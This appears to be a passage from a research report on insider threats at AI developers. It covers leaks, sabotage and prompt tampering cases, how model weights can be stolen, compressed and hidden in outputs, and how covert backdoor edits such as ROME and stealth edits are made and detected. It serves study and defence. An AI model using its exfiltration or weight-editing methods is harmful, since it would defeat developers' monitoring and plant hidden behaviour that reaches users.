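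A company and its employee may also disagree about whether a document was secret. In April 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said in an interview that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He believed that his complaints about the company's security had contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. No court has examined either account, so this report includes the case only as an allegation.

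### Conversations

Abdulrahman Alfozan had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He could enter its offices in San Francisco, but he had no authority to use a certain executive conference room or join meetings there. Prosecutors accuse him of bugging that room, but not of taking a model.

According to the complaint described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and nobody has said publicly what it captured.

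Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, describes how investigators connected the device to Alfozan. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded him near it nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI added a camera inside, which allegedly filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag and reportedly found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. According to the complaint, he had also used a workplace software tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

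The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He is presumed innocent. As of 14 October, no plea had been reported, and nobody had alleged that a foreign government directed him (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

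Prosecutors have since emphasised his ties to Saudi Arabia. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), they said in a filing that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture there. They also said a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had bought the family one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, because they planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to become a citizen. A judge ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The ruling concerned flight risk and did not settle whether he planted the device.

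OpenAI said that it had "no indications" at the time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. Constantin's article reports this as a statement that none were taken, which is a stronger claim, since a company could truthfully report no indications even if its logs were poor.

In an older case, from July 2019, a contractor who reviewed Dutch-language recordings of users to improve speech recognition in Google's voice assistant passed more than 1,000 of them to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. VRT found that the assistant had made about 150 of the recordings without anyone giving it the command to listen. Google learned of the leak from the broadcast, confirmed that a reviewer had broken its data-security rules and promised to act. Giving the recordings to a journalist counts as misuse under the definition used here, even though the public had good reason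 to want to know what the leak revealed.

No AI developer seems to have publicly confirmed that an employee snooped on customers' chats with a language model. It would be surprising if this had never happened, given how often hospital staff, police officers and Facebook employees have looked up people they knew. Such snooping might be visible only in an access log.

### Weights

The two best-known leaks of weights came from outside the companies that trained the models. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a public download link to the full weights on the message board 4chan. Meta learned of the leak at the same time as the public and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but by then the files had spread too widely to recover.

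Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Most accounts assume that an approved researcher passed on a legitimate copy, which would make the leaker a partner who misused access. Meta said only that some people had tried to get around its approval process, so the leaker may instead have obtained approval by deception. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to criticise its safeguards. The following month Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence, which greatly reduced the leak's commercial importance.

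Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and enthusiasts noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial product. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The files held an old model, compressed by storing its weights at lower precision, and the copy carried a watermark. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. He jokingly suggested that the poster credit Mistral, and did not demand that the site remove the files.

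In both cases the developer had already sent the weights to other organisations, whose staff it could neither vet nor monitor, so neither leak shows that an employee could copy a leading developer's most closely guarded model. No developer has publicly confirmed that an insider stole such a model. People would probably notice if someone posted one online, as they did with miqu, so the lack of known cases is decent evidence that public leaks are rare. It is much weaker evidence that private sales are rare, because neither the buyer nor the seller would have any reason to announce one.

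### Instructions

xAI has twice blamed unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users who asked to see Grok's instructions found that they told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI reversed it. On this account the employee had permission to edit the prompt but had skipped approval, which makes it misuse.

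The second change came on 14 May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to direct a particular response on a political topic, and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

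xAI did not name the person responsible or announce any punishment, so outsiders can't tell whether the change came from a junior engineer or from somebody senior enough to ignore the rules. All the evidence that either change was unauthorised comes from xAI, which had an interest in presenting them that way. The changes themselves are harder to doubt, because thousands of people saw the results.

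Grok also published antisemitic posts in July 2025, but xAI attributed them to its own faulty update and did not allege that anyone acted without permission, so they do not belong among the insider cases.

### Training runs

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has made the most direct accusation of sabotage. In October 2024 it confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had "maliciously interfered" with model training for a research project. Interns on the team could run code on shared computing clusters. Anonymous posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had hidden malicious code in model files, so that it ran when colleagues loaded them, and had stopped or corrupted their experiments for weeks. ByteDance did not confirm those technical details.

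The posts also claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and main language models were unaffected. It had dismissed the intern in August, two months before its statement, and seems to have commented publicly only because the rumours had spread.

In November 2024 ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Tian reportedly denied responsibility. A month later, an image-generation paper with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The accusation comes from ByteDance, and there is no independent public account of what happened to the training runs.

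If ByteDance's account is correct, an insider with fairly ordinary permissions damaged other people's models. But the alleged aim was to make experiments fail, which researchers will eventually notice. Someone who wanted a model to work normally while serving a hidden purpose would have to avoid such disruption.

### No confirmed covert edit or backdoor

No leading developer has publicly confirmed that an insider secretly edited the weights of one of its models or planted a backdoor in it. The Grok changes are the closest in purpose, since somebody tried to alter what a model told the public about politics, but they affected the system prompt, which users could ask to see. The method alleged in the ByteDance case is closer to secret tampering with weights, but the alleged result was failed experiments, with no suggestion that hidden behaviour reached a released model.

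Such acts may be rare. Few employees can change the weights of an important model, and fewer could do so without damaging it. Most of the insiders described above apparently wanted a better job, a business of their own or information about other people, and a backdoor would not have helped them get any of these. Stealing a document is easier than altering a model, and the document's value to a rival is obvious.

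The other reading is that covert edits have happened and nobody has detected or disclosed them. The best evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched in 2019 to find hidden behaviour in AI models. TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods. The first looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast and works well on small models, especially when investigators have clean models for comparison, but its effectiveness "degrades significantly" on large and complex ones. The second works backwards to find the input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it needs much more computation, and large language models accept far too many possible inputs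 to search them all.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. They also found that models that learn misleading shortcuts from their training data can develop weaknesses similar to those a saboteur might plant. This makes misuse harder to prove, because a developer that found a strange trigger in its own model might reasonably blame a minor training fault and never look for a culprit.

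These findings are a little too pessimistic for a developer checking its own staff, because TrojAI concentrated on organisations that receive a finished model from somebody else and often can't see how it was trained. A developer can compare checkpoints, rerun parts of training and look up who changed which file, provided it has kept the right records and somebody checks them. Google's experience with Ding is a warning that records may go unchecked.

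A company that finds a backdoor in its product also has strong commercial reasons to fix it without disclosing it. ByteDance said nothing publicly for two months about an intern it had already dismissed, and Facebook's dismissals of staff who abused user data took six years to become public. When companies did speak promptly, as xAI and Mistral did, outsiders had usually noticed the problem first.

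Estimates of how often insiders covertly edit model weights depend heavily on the share of cases that become public. As a rough illustration, suppose 2,000 people at leading developers have been able to change model weights for three years, which makes 6,000 person-years. If every covert edit became public, the absence of any known case would make a true rate above about one per 2,000 people a year unlikely. If only one edit in twenty became public, a rate as high as one per 100 people a year would still be consistent with no known cases. The absence of known cases probably rules out frequent, clumsy tampering with released models, because users would have noticed some of it, but it is very weak evidence about careful tampering.

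## Extraction: copying weights and reading internal state

Most of the insiders in the recorded cases sought documents. An AI developer also holds its models' weights, activations, caches and output scores, each of which gives an insider something different. These vary greatly in size, and size largely determines whether a developer can stop them from leaving over a network.

### What a stolen model offers

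When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can log their conversations, block dangerous requests and close their accounts, but it can do none of this to someone running a stolen copy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in a May 2025 security report that thieves could run stolen weights on outside hardware, beyond its monitoring and safeguards, and so have persistent access to the model.

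A thief could also remove the protections built into the model. A commercial model refuses some requests because its developer trained it to, and anyone with the weights can undo that with more training. Anthropic thinks this would probably be easy. A stolen helpful-only variant would have few of these protections to remove.

An insider with run access may already be able to use a powerful model for harmful work, so stealing the weights might not add much capability. The main gains are that the copy still works after the insider leaves the company and that nobody logs its use. The insider could also sell it. But running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, and a stolen copy loses value as better models appear.

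### Conversations in caches and activations

Internal state is valuable mainly for what it reveals about users. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of a user's text an attacker could recover from a key-value cache. It assumes the attacker has both the cache and the model's weights, as some infrastructure staff might.

The experiments used 1,000 samples of real chatbot conversations and seven open models with between one billion and eight billion weights. For five of the models, the attacker had the exact weights and had studied how the model handled known text. In those cases, the attacker could recover text almost identical to the original using the cache from a single layer.

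Recovery depended heavily on having the right weights. When the target was a fine-tuned model and the attacker had only the public model it was based on, the recovered material scored between about 0.26 and 0.89 for similarity to the original, depending on the layer, where 1 is a perfect match. With the weights of an unrelated model, the score fell below 0.1, which is no better than guessing. A developer that keeps its weights secret therefore has good reason not to give one person access to both caches and weights. Separating them protects a service built on a public model much less, because anyone can download something close to the right weights.

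Encrypting the cache would help, but Luo and colleagues say services almost always process and store caches unencrypted, since encrypting so much data would slow replies. They propose a faster defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret transformations that still let the model use it. In their tests, it reduced the text recovered from the cache to noise and mostly added less than 1% to response time. An insider who could obtain the secret transformations could presumably still read the cache.

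Some services also share cached results between customers whose prompts contain the same text. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an outsider can exploit this by sending a guess and timing the reply, since a fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text. Keeping each user's cache separate prevents this but loses much of caching's speed benefit. Luo and colleagues doubt that these attacks are practical against modern systems. Such systems typically match text in blocks of 16 tokens, so an outsider would have to guess a whole block at once, while an insider who can read the cache directly doesn't need to guess.

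Activations can also reveal what a user wrote, and Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed text from them. They consider caches the richer target, partly because a cache must persist while the model writes its answer, whereas most activations are discarded almost immediately. Researchers do save some activations to study later, and if those come from real conversations, it would be sensible to protect them as carefully as the conversations.

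### What output scores reveal

Output scores can leak information about the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, using only the access ordinary paying customers had.

The last step in a language model turns a list of *h* numbers, the final activation, into one score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a matrix of weights, **W**:

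scores = **W** × final activation

The vocabulary size, *l*, is much larger than the activation size, *h*. In one version of LLaMA, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096. The lists of scores therefore have only *h* independent directions of variation, however many prompts a customer sends. Someone who collects more than *h* lists can count those directions to find the model's width, then work out **W** up to a mathematical transformation.

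Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder.

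The researchers knew of no commercial service that gave customers the full list of scores, so they had to rebuild it from partial information. An insider with a debugging tool may be able to see the full list. The gain would still be modest, because the method recovers only the final layer, which is a small part of a model. Leaked scores matter most for staff who are allowed to run a model but not to read its weights.

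### Why size helps the defender

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending that file takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. A developer that slows its outgoing connections therefore has more time to notice a theft in progress.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed going further by capping the total data leaving a developer's servers so tightly that even an attacker who fully controlled them could not get the weights out, while customers still received their answers. This works only if customers' ordinary traffic is not much larger than the model. In a reply to readers, Greenblatt thought the two were reasonably likely to be of comparable size for a company's most capable model. One reader had objected that small leaks add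 up, since leaking 128 bytes in each of a billion monthly sessions would be enough to copy a 0.64-terabyte model in about five months.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced in May 2025 the first version of a control that limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, and can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being noticed. It also said that setting up the control had required it to learn what data was leaving its systems, which had already helped it detect and respond to threats.

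In May 2025, Anthropic's new security standard covered "basic insiders", meaning people without access to systems that process weights. Anthropic did not claim to be secure against "sophisticated insiders", who have such access or can request it temporarily and are therefore best placed to copy a model. It put them out of scope and intended to improve its protections against them later.

The size of a cache also doesn't protect the conversation it holds. A cache can occupy gigabytes, but an insider who reconstructs the text from it on the company's systems needs to take only the text. Two thousand words are about 12 kilobytes, which takes about a hundredth of a second to send at 10 megabits per second.

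### Compression

A thief can shrink the weight file before sending it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that most research on compressing models aims to keep them fast to run. A thief can accept a smaller, damaged file and repair it later with more training.

Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data used to train the original. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, but they base that estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the retrained model.

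If similar compression worked on a model with a trillion weights, the transfer times would fall sharply:

| Storage per weight | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (one byte) | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 bit | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 0.1 bit | 12.5 gigabytes | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Brown and colleagues use a simple model to show how compressing the weights makes theft more likely to succeed. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the chance that a transfer lasting *T* days finishes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 160-day transfer succeeds about 20% of the time. Compressing the file 16-fold shortens the transfer to ten days and raises the chance of success to about 90%.

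The main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, so it isn't certain that frontier models would still work after the same compression. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress more easily, which would make their weights easier to steal. A prudent developer would set its limits on the assumption that a stolen file could be perhaps a tenth of the nominal size.

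They favour forensic watermarks over the other defences they examined. These are hidden marks in the weights that let a developer recognise its own model after a theft. Watermarks are cheap, and the leaked Mistral model carried one. They don't prevent copying, but if each authorised copy had a different mark, the developer could tell which one had leaked, which might worry an employee more than it would a foreign hacker.

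A developer can also compress its legitimate traffic so that it can set a tighter upload limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, found that asking a model to rewrite an answer more briefly, then compressing the result, reduced it to about 3% of its original size. If all of a service's traffic shrank that much, its upload limit could be about 30 times lower. However, users would receive a reworded answer, and a computer outside the protected area would have to decompress it.

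### Data hidden in ordinary answers

Even under a strict limit on outgoing data, a model that serves customers must send them text. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in that text through small choices of wording, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this.

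The method relies on a language model's randomness being repeatable. The model usually picks each token partly by chance, but the computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A second computer running the same model with the same prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. The developer therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server reruns a random sample of them. If an answer contains tokens that the model should not have picked, someone may have tampered with it.

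The match is never quite perfect, because processors can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In these experiments, rounding left the choice of token open about 2% of the time, and an attacker can still hide information in those choices. If the checker would accept *k* different tokens at one position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and zero for one.

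Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts with four open models of up to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, they calculated that an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. With a terabyte of daily traffic, the minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model would rise from about one day to more than 200 days, by which time the model might be out of date. Rinberg and colleagues report a false alarm rate of below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the main text.

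The 200-day figure applies only if the weights cannot be compressed. If 16-fold compression worked, the time would drop to less than two weeks. That may still be enough for a security team to act, but it leaves much less margin.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an alarm that goes off at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. Over runs of 250 responses, it went off in at least 98% of the harmless runs and missed one of the two kinds of attack entirely. The test is slightly harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left each developer to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens. But a company that used the method in the simplest way would have had so many false alarms that it would have learned to ignore them.

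Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence across responses. Their monitor first measures how often harmless responses contain suspicious mismatches, then raises its estimate of risk whenever new responses exceed that rate. They capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, provided that traffic continued to resemble the harmless sample. In their tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses.

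Attackers who knew the seed did better, because they could limit themselves to places where a mismatch looked like rounding. On one of the four models, the monitor detected none of these attacks within 250 responses, even when they leaked about 0.03 bits per token. Stealing a one-terabyte file at that rate would take over 260 trillion tokens, while stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. Output checking therefore protects weights much better than it protects passwords and keys, and a stolen key may give an insider another way to reach the weights.

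The approach also assumes that no one has tampered with the checking server or its logs, so a developer would need to prevent the staff who run the main servers from accessing either.

### Drives, laptops and approved transfers

Karvonen (2024) notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights can leave a data centre through its internet connection or on a hard drive that someone carries out. An insider may therefore not need the monitored connection, and network limits are the last line of defence only if the building is physically secure. A pocket-sized drive can hold one terabyte, which takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second.

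Brown and colleagues state that their attacker is not a physical insider and can't use a USB drive. Rinberg and colleagues exclude stolen storage devices from their analysis, along with uploads through a developer's laptop, which is one of the more obvious routes for an employee. Both technical studies therefore provide good evidence about an attacker who has taken over a server from outside, but much less about an engineer with permission to copy checkpoints.

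Approved transfers are another gap. A developer may need to move whole models between data centres or send them to a partner, and someone who arranges these transfers could misdirect one without exceeding any limit. The LLaMA and Mistral models leaked after their developers had sent copies to others.

Bandwidth limits are still worth having because they rule out the easiest method, uploading the file from a desk. They push a thief towards methods that need physical access, a false justification or a colleague's help, each of which gives the developer another chance to notice the theft.

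### Know-how has no size defence

A developer's technical know-how is much harder to confine. The 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding copied from Google would be about six megabytes as plain text, which would take about five seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose RAND report appeared in July 2026, say that such knowledge has no natural "size defense". Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are also among the shortest. Experts told them that the transformer's attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

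Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method could improve every model the thief builds afterwards. To use the method, the thief needs computers, data and engineers, but someone without them could still sell it to a company that has them. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain know-how, in nine categories. They took most of the list from RAND's earlier study of model weights and added six more, including watching a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and approaching former employees. They also warn that an internal AI assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal restricted work to an employee not cleared to see it.

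Twenty specialists helped assess these threats through a workshop in May 2025 and separate contributions. They consistently ranked human sources above technical attacks, and thought that even an amateur could exploit a former employee or an exposed password. These are expert judgements rather than incident counts, but they fit the recorded cases, in which insiders mostly took documents.

The report sets out five levels of protection for know-how. Each level is designed for a more capable attacker than the last and builds on RAND's equivalent level for weights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and telling staff only what they need to know. Level three, which is meant to stop insiders and organised criminals, divides research into formal compartments, monitors staff for unusual behaviour, and bans removable drives and personal devices. Level four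 adds strict rules on foreign travel and checks on people leaving secure workspaces. Level five, intended to counter the most determined states, forbids remote work on protected ideas and includes on-site living quarters.

The specialists broadly agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Few disputed that the strictest measures would work better and be very costly. They disagreed about whether protecting ideas justified those measures, since researchers who can't talk freely to colleagues will probably have fewer ideas. A company can lock up its weights without most of its staff noticing, but they would notice restrictions on sharing what they know.

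## Covert weight edits

In a covert weight edit, someone secretly and without approval changes a finished or saved checkpoint or replaces it with another. An insider with write access can do serious harm this way without taking anything out of the company. Planting behaviour through the training data is a separate problem, because the developer's own training process then writes that behaviour into the weights.

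### Kinds of edit

The crudest edit damages the model by adding random noise to the weights or setting a large share of them to zero, which makes the model worse at most tasks. A targeted edit changes selected weights so that the model behaves differently on one subject, or in response to one input, and otherwise works as before. An insider could also train a finished checkpoint briefly on a few chosen examples. This takes less expertise than a targeted edit, since the training algorithm determines which weights change, but it tends to alter far more of them. Finally, an insider could replace the checkpoint with a different model they had prepared elsewhere.

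Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights as a lower priority than poisoned training data, because they think these leave "clear forensic signatures". Swaps are an exception that does concern them. Their argument is convincing for the two examples they give, noise and zeroed weights. Zeroes are easy to count. Noise raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Developers routinely record the loss of each checkpoint they save, so a sudden jump would stand out if somebody measured the loss again after the tampering. Whether targeted edits leave comparable traces depends on how they work.

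### Rewriting a single association

Researchers developed targeted editing to correct outdated facts without retraining a model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that much later work builds on.

They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the numbers that represented the subject so that the model tended to stop giving the right answer, and then restored the original activations one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, made the right answer much more likely again. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

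ROME treats part of a feed-forward block as a store of key-value pairs. (These have nothing to do with the key-value cache.) A key is a list of numbers that the block computes for a subject, such as the Space Needle. The value is the list of numbers that the block returns, which carries what the model associates with the subject. A matrix of weights, **W**, turns keys into values by multiplication. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the editor needs a new matrix, **Ŵ**, that returns a different value for that key and nearly the same values as before for all the others. The problem has an exact solution:

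**Ŵ** = **W** + **Λ**(**C**⁻¹**k**)ᵀ

**Λ** = (**v** − **Wk**) / ((**C**⁻¹**k**)ᵀ**k**)

Here **k** is the subject's key and **v** is the new value. The original matrix returns **Wk**, so **v** − **Wk** is the correction the edit must supply, and **Λ** is that correction after scaling. **C** equals **KK**ᵀ, where the columns of **K** are the keys already in the store and ᵀ means transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Meng and colleagues estimated **C** from a sample of Wikipedia text. **C** captures which patterns are common among existing keys, and its inverse, **C**⁻¹, reduces the edit's effect on those patterns.

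Multiplying the edited matrix **Ŵ** by the key **k** gives exactly the target value **v**. For any other key, the output changes by **Λ** times a single number, which is small for most unrelated keys. The update is "rank-one" because every row it adds to the matrix is a multiple of the same list of numbers. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit.

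### Side effects

Later work found that edits disturb a model more than the formula suggests, especially when someone edits the same model repeatedly. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested edited models on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points, but after 100 edits accuracy was close to zero. Their explanation is that a model's activations vary very little in some directions, so even a slight push in one of them is large compared with what the later layers normally receive.

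Newer methods do better. Ren and colleagues found that one of them, AlphaEdit, hardly affected reasoning even after 100 edits, although *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that it did substantial damage when used to edit thousands of facts at once. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to existing methods that substantially preserves a model's general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits.

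An insider with one aim may need only one edit, so the damage caused by repeated editing does little to protect the developer. A single edit can still disturb the model's other knowledge. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The edited model gave the intended answer 99% of the time but scored only 42% for locality, a measure of whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Even so, the paper found that malicious edits largely preserved general capabilities. A broad benchmark would therefore probably miss the edit, and a narrower test would find it only if the developer asked about the right subject.

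Models that reason at length before answering seem harder to edit. Ren and colleagues found that a single ROME edit to one such model produced the intended answer only 36% of the time, and that edited models often reasoned their way back to the old fact. This is mildly reassuring, since the most capable models now reason this way. But methods like ROME were built to change facts, and an insider might want to change something else.

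### Edits that implant harmful behaviour

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used editing to implant false claims such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Using ROME on Llama 3, they implanted 90% of claims about everyday subjects and 52% of claims that used specialist terms. They also found that inserting one prejudiced sentence about women could make a model more biased in its answers to other questions, including questions about race. Such spillover makes the edit more harmful but also easier for the developer to notice.

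*Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) describes an even narrower edit, in which a small change to the weights can determine a model's response to one prompt of the attacker's choice. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the training data. *Position* (2025), a paper on the risks of editing, gives the example of a bank that uses a model to decide loan applications. Someone who had tampered with the model could guarantee approval by including certain words in an application, and ordinary applicants would notice nothing unusual.

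### Traces in behaviour and in the weights

The best evidence on whether developers could detect such edits comes from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, November 2026). Tanveer tried small edits on 18 models from 14 families, with between 124 million and 31 billion weights. Each edit was meant to make the model produce a chosen text when its input contained a chosen trigger. At the default settings, eight models produced the exact text. Two more did so after larger changes, and one with different triggers. The remaining seven never did, although Tanveer's records for some of them are incomplete.

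The edit to Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, was the hardest to notice from the outside. It altered 6,092 weights, about 0.0002% of the total, and took five and a half minutes. Tanveer compared the original and edited models on eight ordinary prompts. Both gave the same most likely next token at every position, and the average KL divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning had a divergence of 0.0566, about 3,800 times as large.

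A change that small would disappear among the normal fluctuations in a developer's loss records, so developers can't rely on those records to reveal a careful edit. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports changes that are also small for a recent editing method. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. That is an average rise in loss of about 0.00003 per edit.

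Tanveer measured behavioural drift in six edited models, and only Phi-2 passed the study's test for low drift. Editing Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity on the eight prompts from 33 to nearly 10,900, which any developer would notice. Eight prompts are also far too few to show that Phi-2 behaved normally in general.

Comparing the weights with a trusted copy was much more effective. Tanveer calculated how much each row of each matrix had changed, and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average. The most heavily altered row in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations above it, so the edit was obvious in the weights even though it had barely affected the model's ordinary behaviour. Tanveer also completed nine attempts to build edits that would escape this kind of check. None produced the exact text, but Tanveer cautions that these attempts do not cover every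 strategy an attacker might try.

The comparison can detect that a model's weights have changed, but it can't show whether the change was malicious. It also flagged a model that had received harmless extra training, whose highest score was 14.1, close to the 14.6 of a model that had learned a backdoor through similar training. Both rounds of training changed 196 matrices, whereas a targeted edit in the same experiment changed three. There was only one model of each kind, so the exact scores mean little, but they suggest that brief extra training is easy to detect and hard to identify as harmless or malicious. An insider could pass off malicious training as routine work.

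Detection is harder without a trusted copy. Tanveer built a scanner for this situation that tries unusual tokens and checks for suspicious output, such as a request to run a program. The test set contained 22 models, five with backdoors. The scanner labelled four of those five as backdoored, and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. Tanveer had refined its rules on some of the same models, so it may well do worse on new ones. The scanner could help an investigator find evidence, but developers can't yet use it to decide which models are safe to release.

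ROME edits can leave a trace that investigators can find without the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split an edited matrix into components and removed the strongest few, expecting these to contain the edit. This restored the original answer for up to 94% of edits to GPT-2 XL, 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component was almost identical to the edit, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components.

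Youssef and colleagues also trained a model to identify the inserted answer from the altered matrix, with 91% to 99% accuracy for ROME edits. This required 600 sample edits and knowledge of which matrix to examine. The technique would suit an investigator who already suspected a particular editing method, but it is less useful for routine checks.

Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore holds for a careful targeted edit mainly when the developer has a trusted copy of the weights and compares the suspect weights with it. Many users who download a model have no such copy, but a developer usually does and can use a simpler check than a statistical one.

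### Hashing, signing, comparing and attesting

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string, 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and there is no publicly known, practical way to construct another file with the same string. The developer first computes the hash of a checkpoint when it approves the model.

The developer then signs the hash with a secret key. Otherwise, an insider could replace both the checkpoint and the recorded hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved that exact hash.

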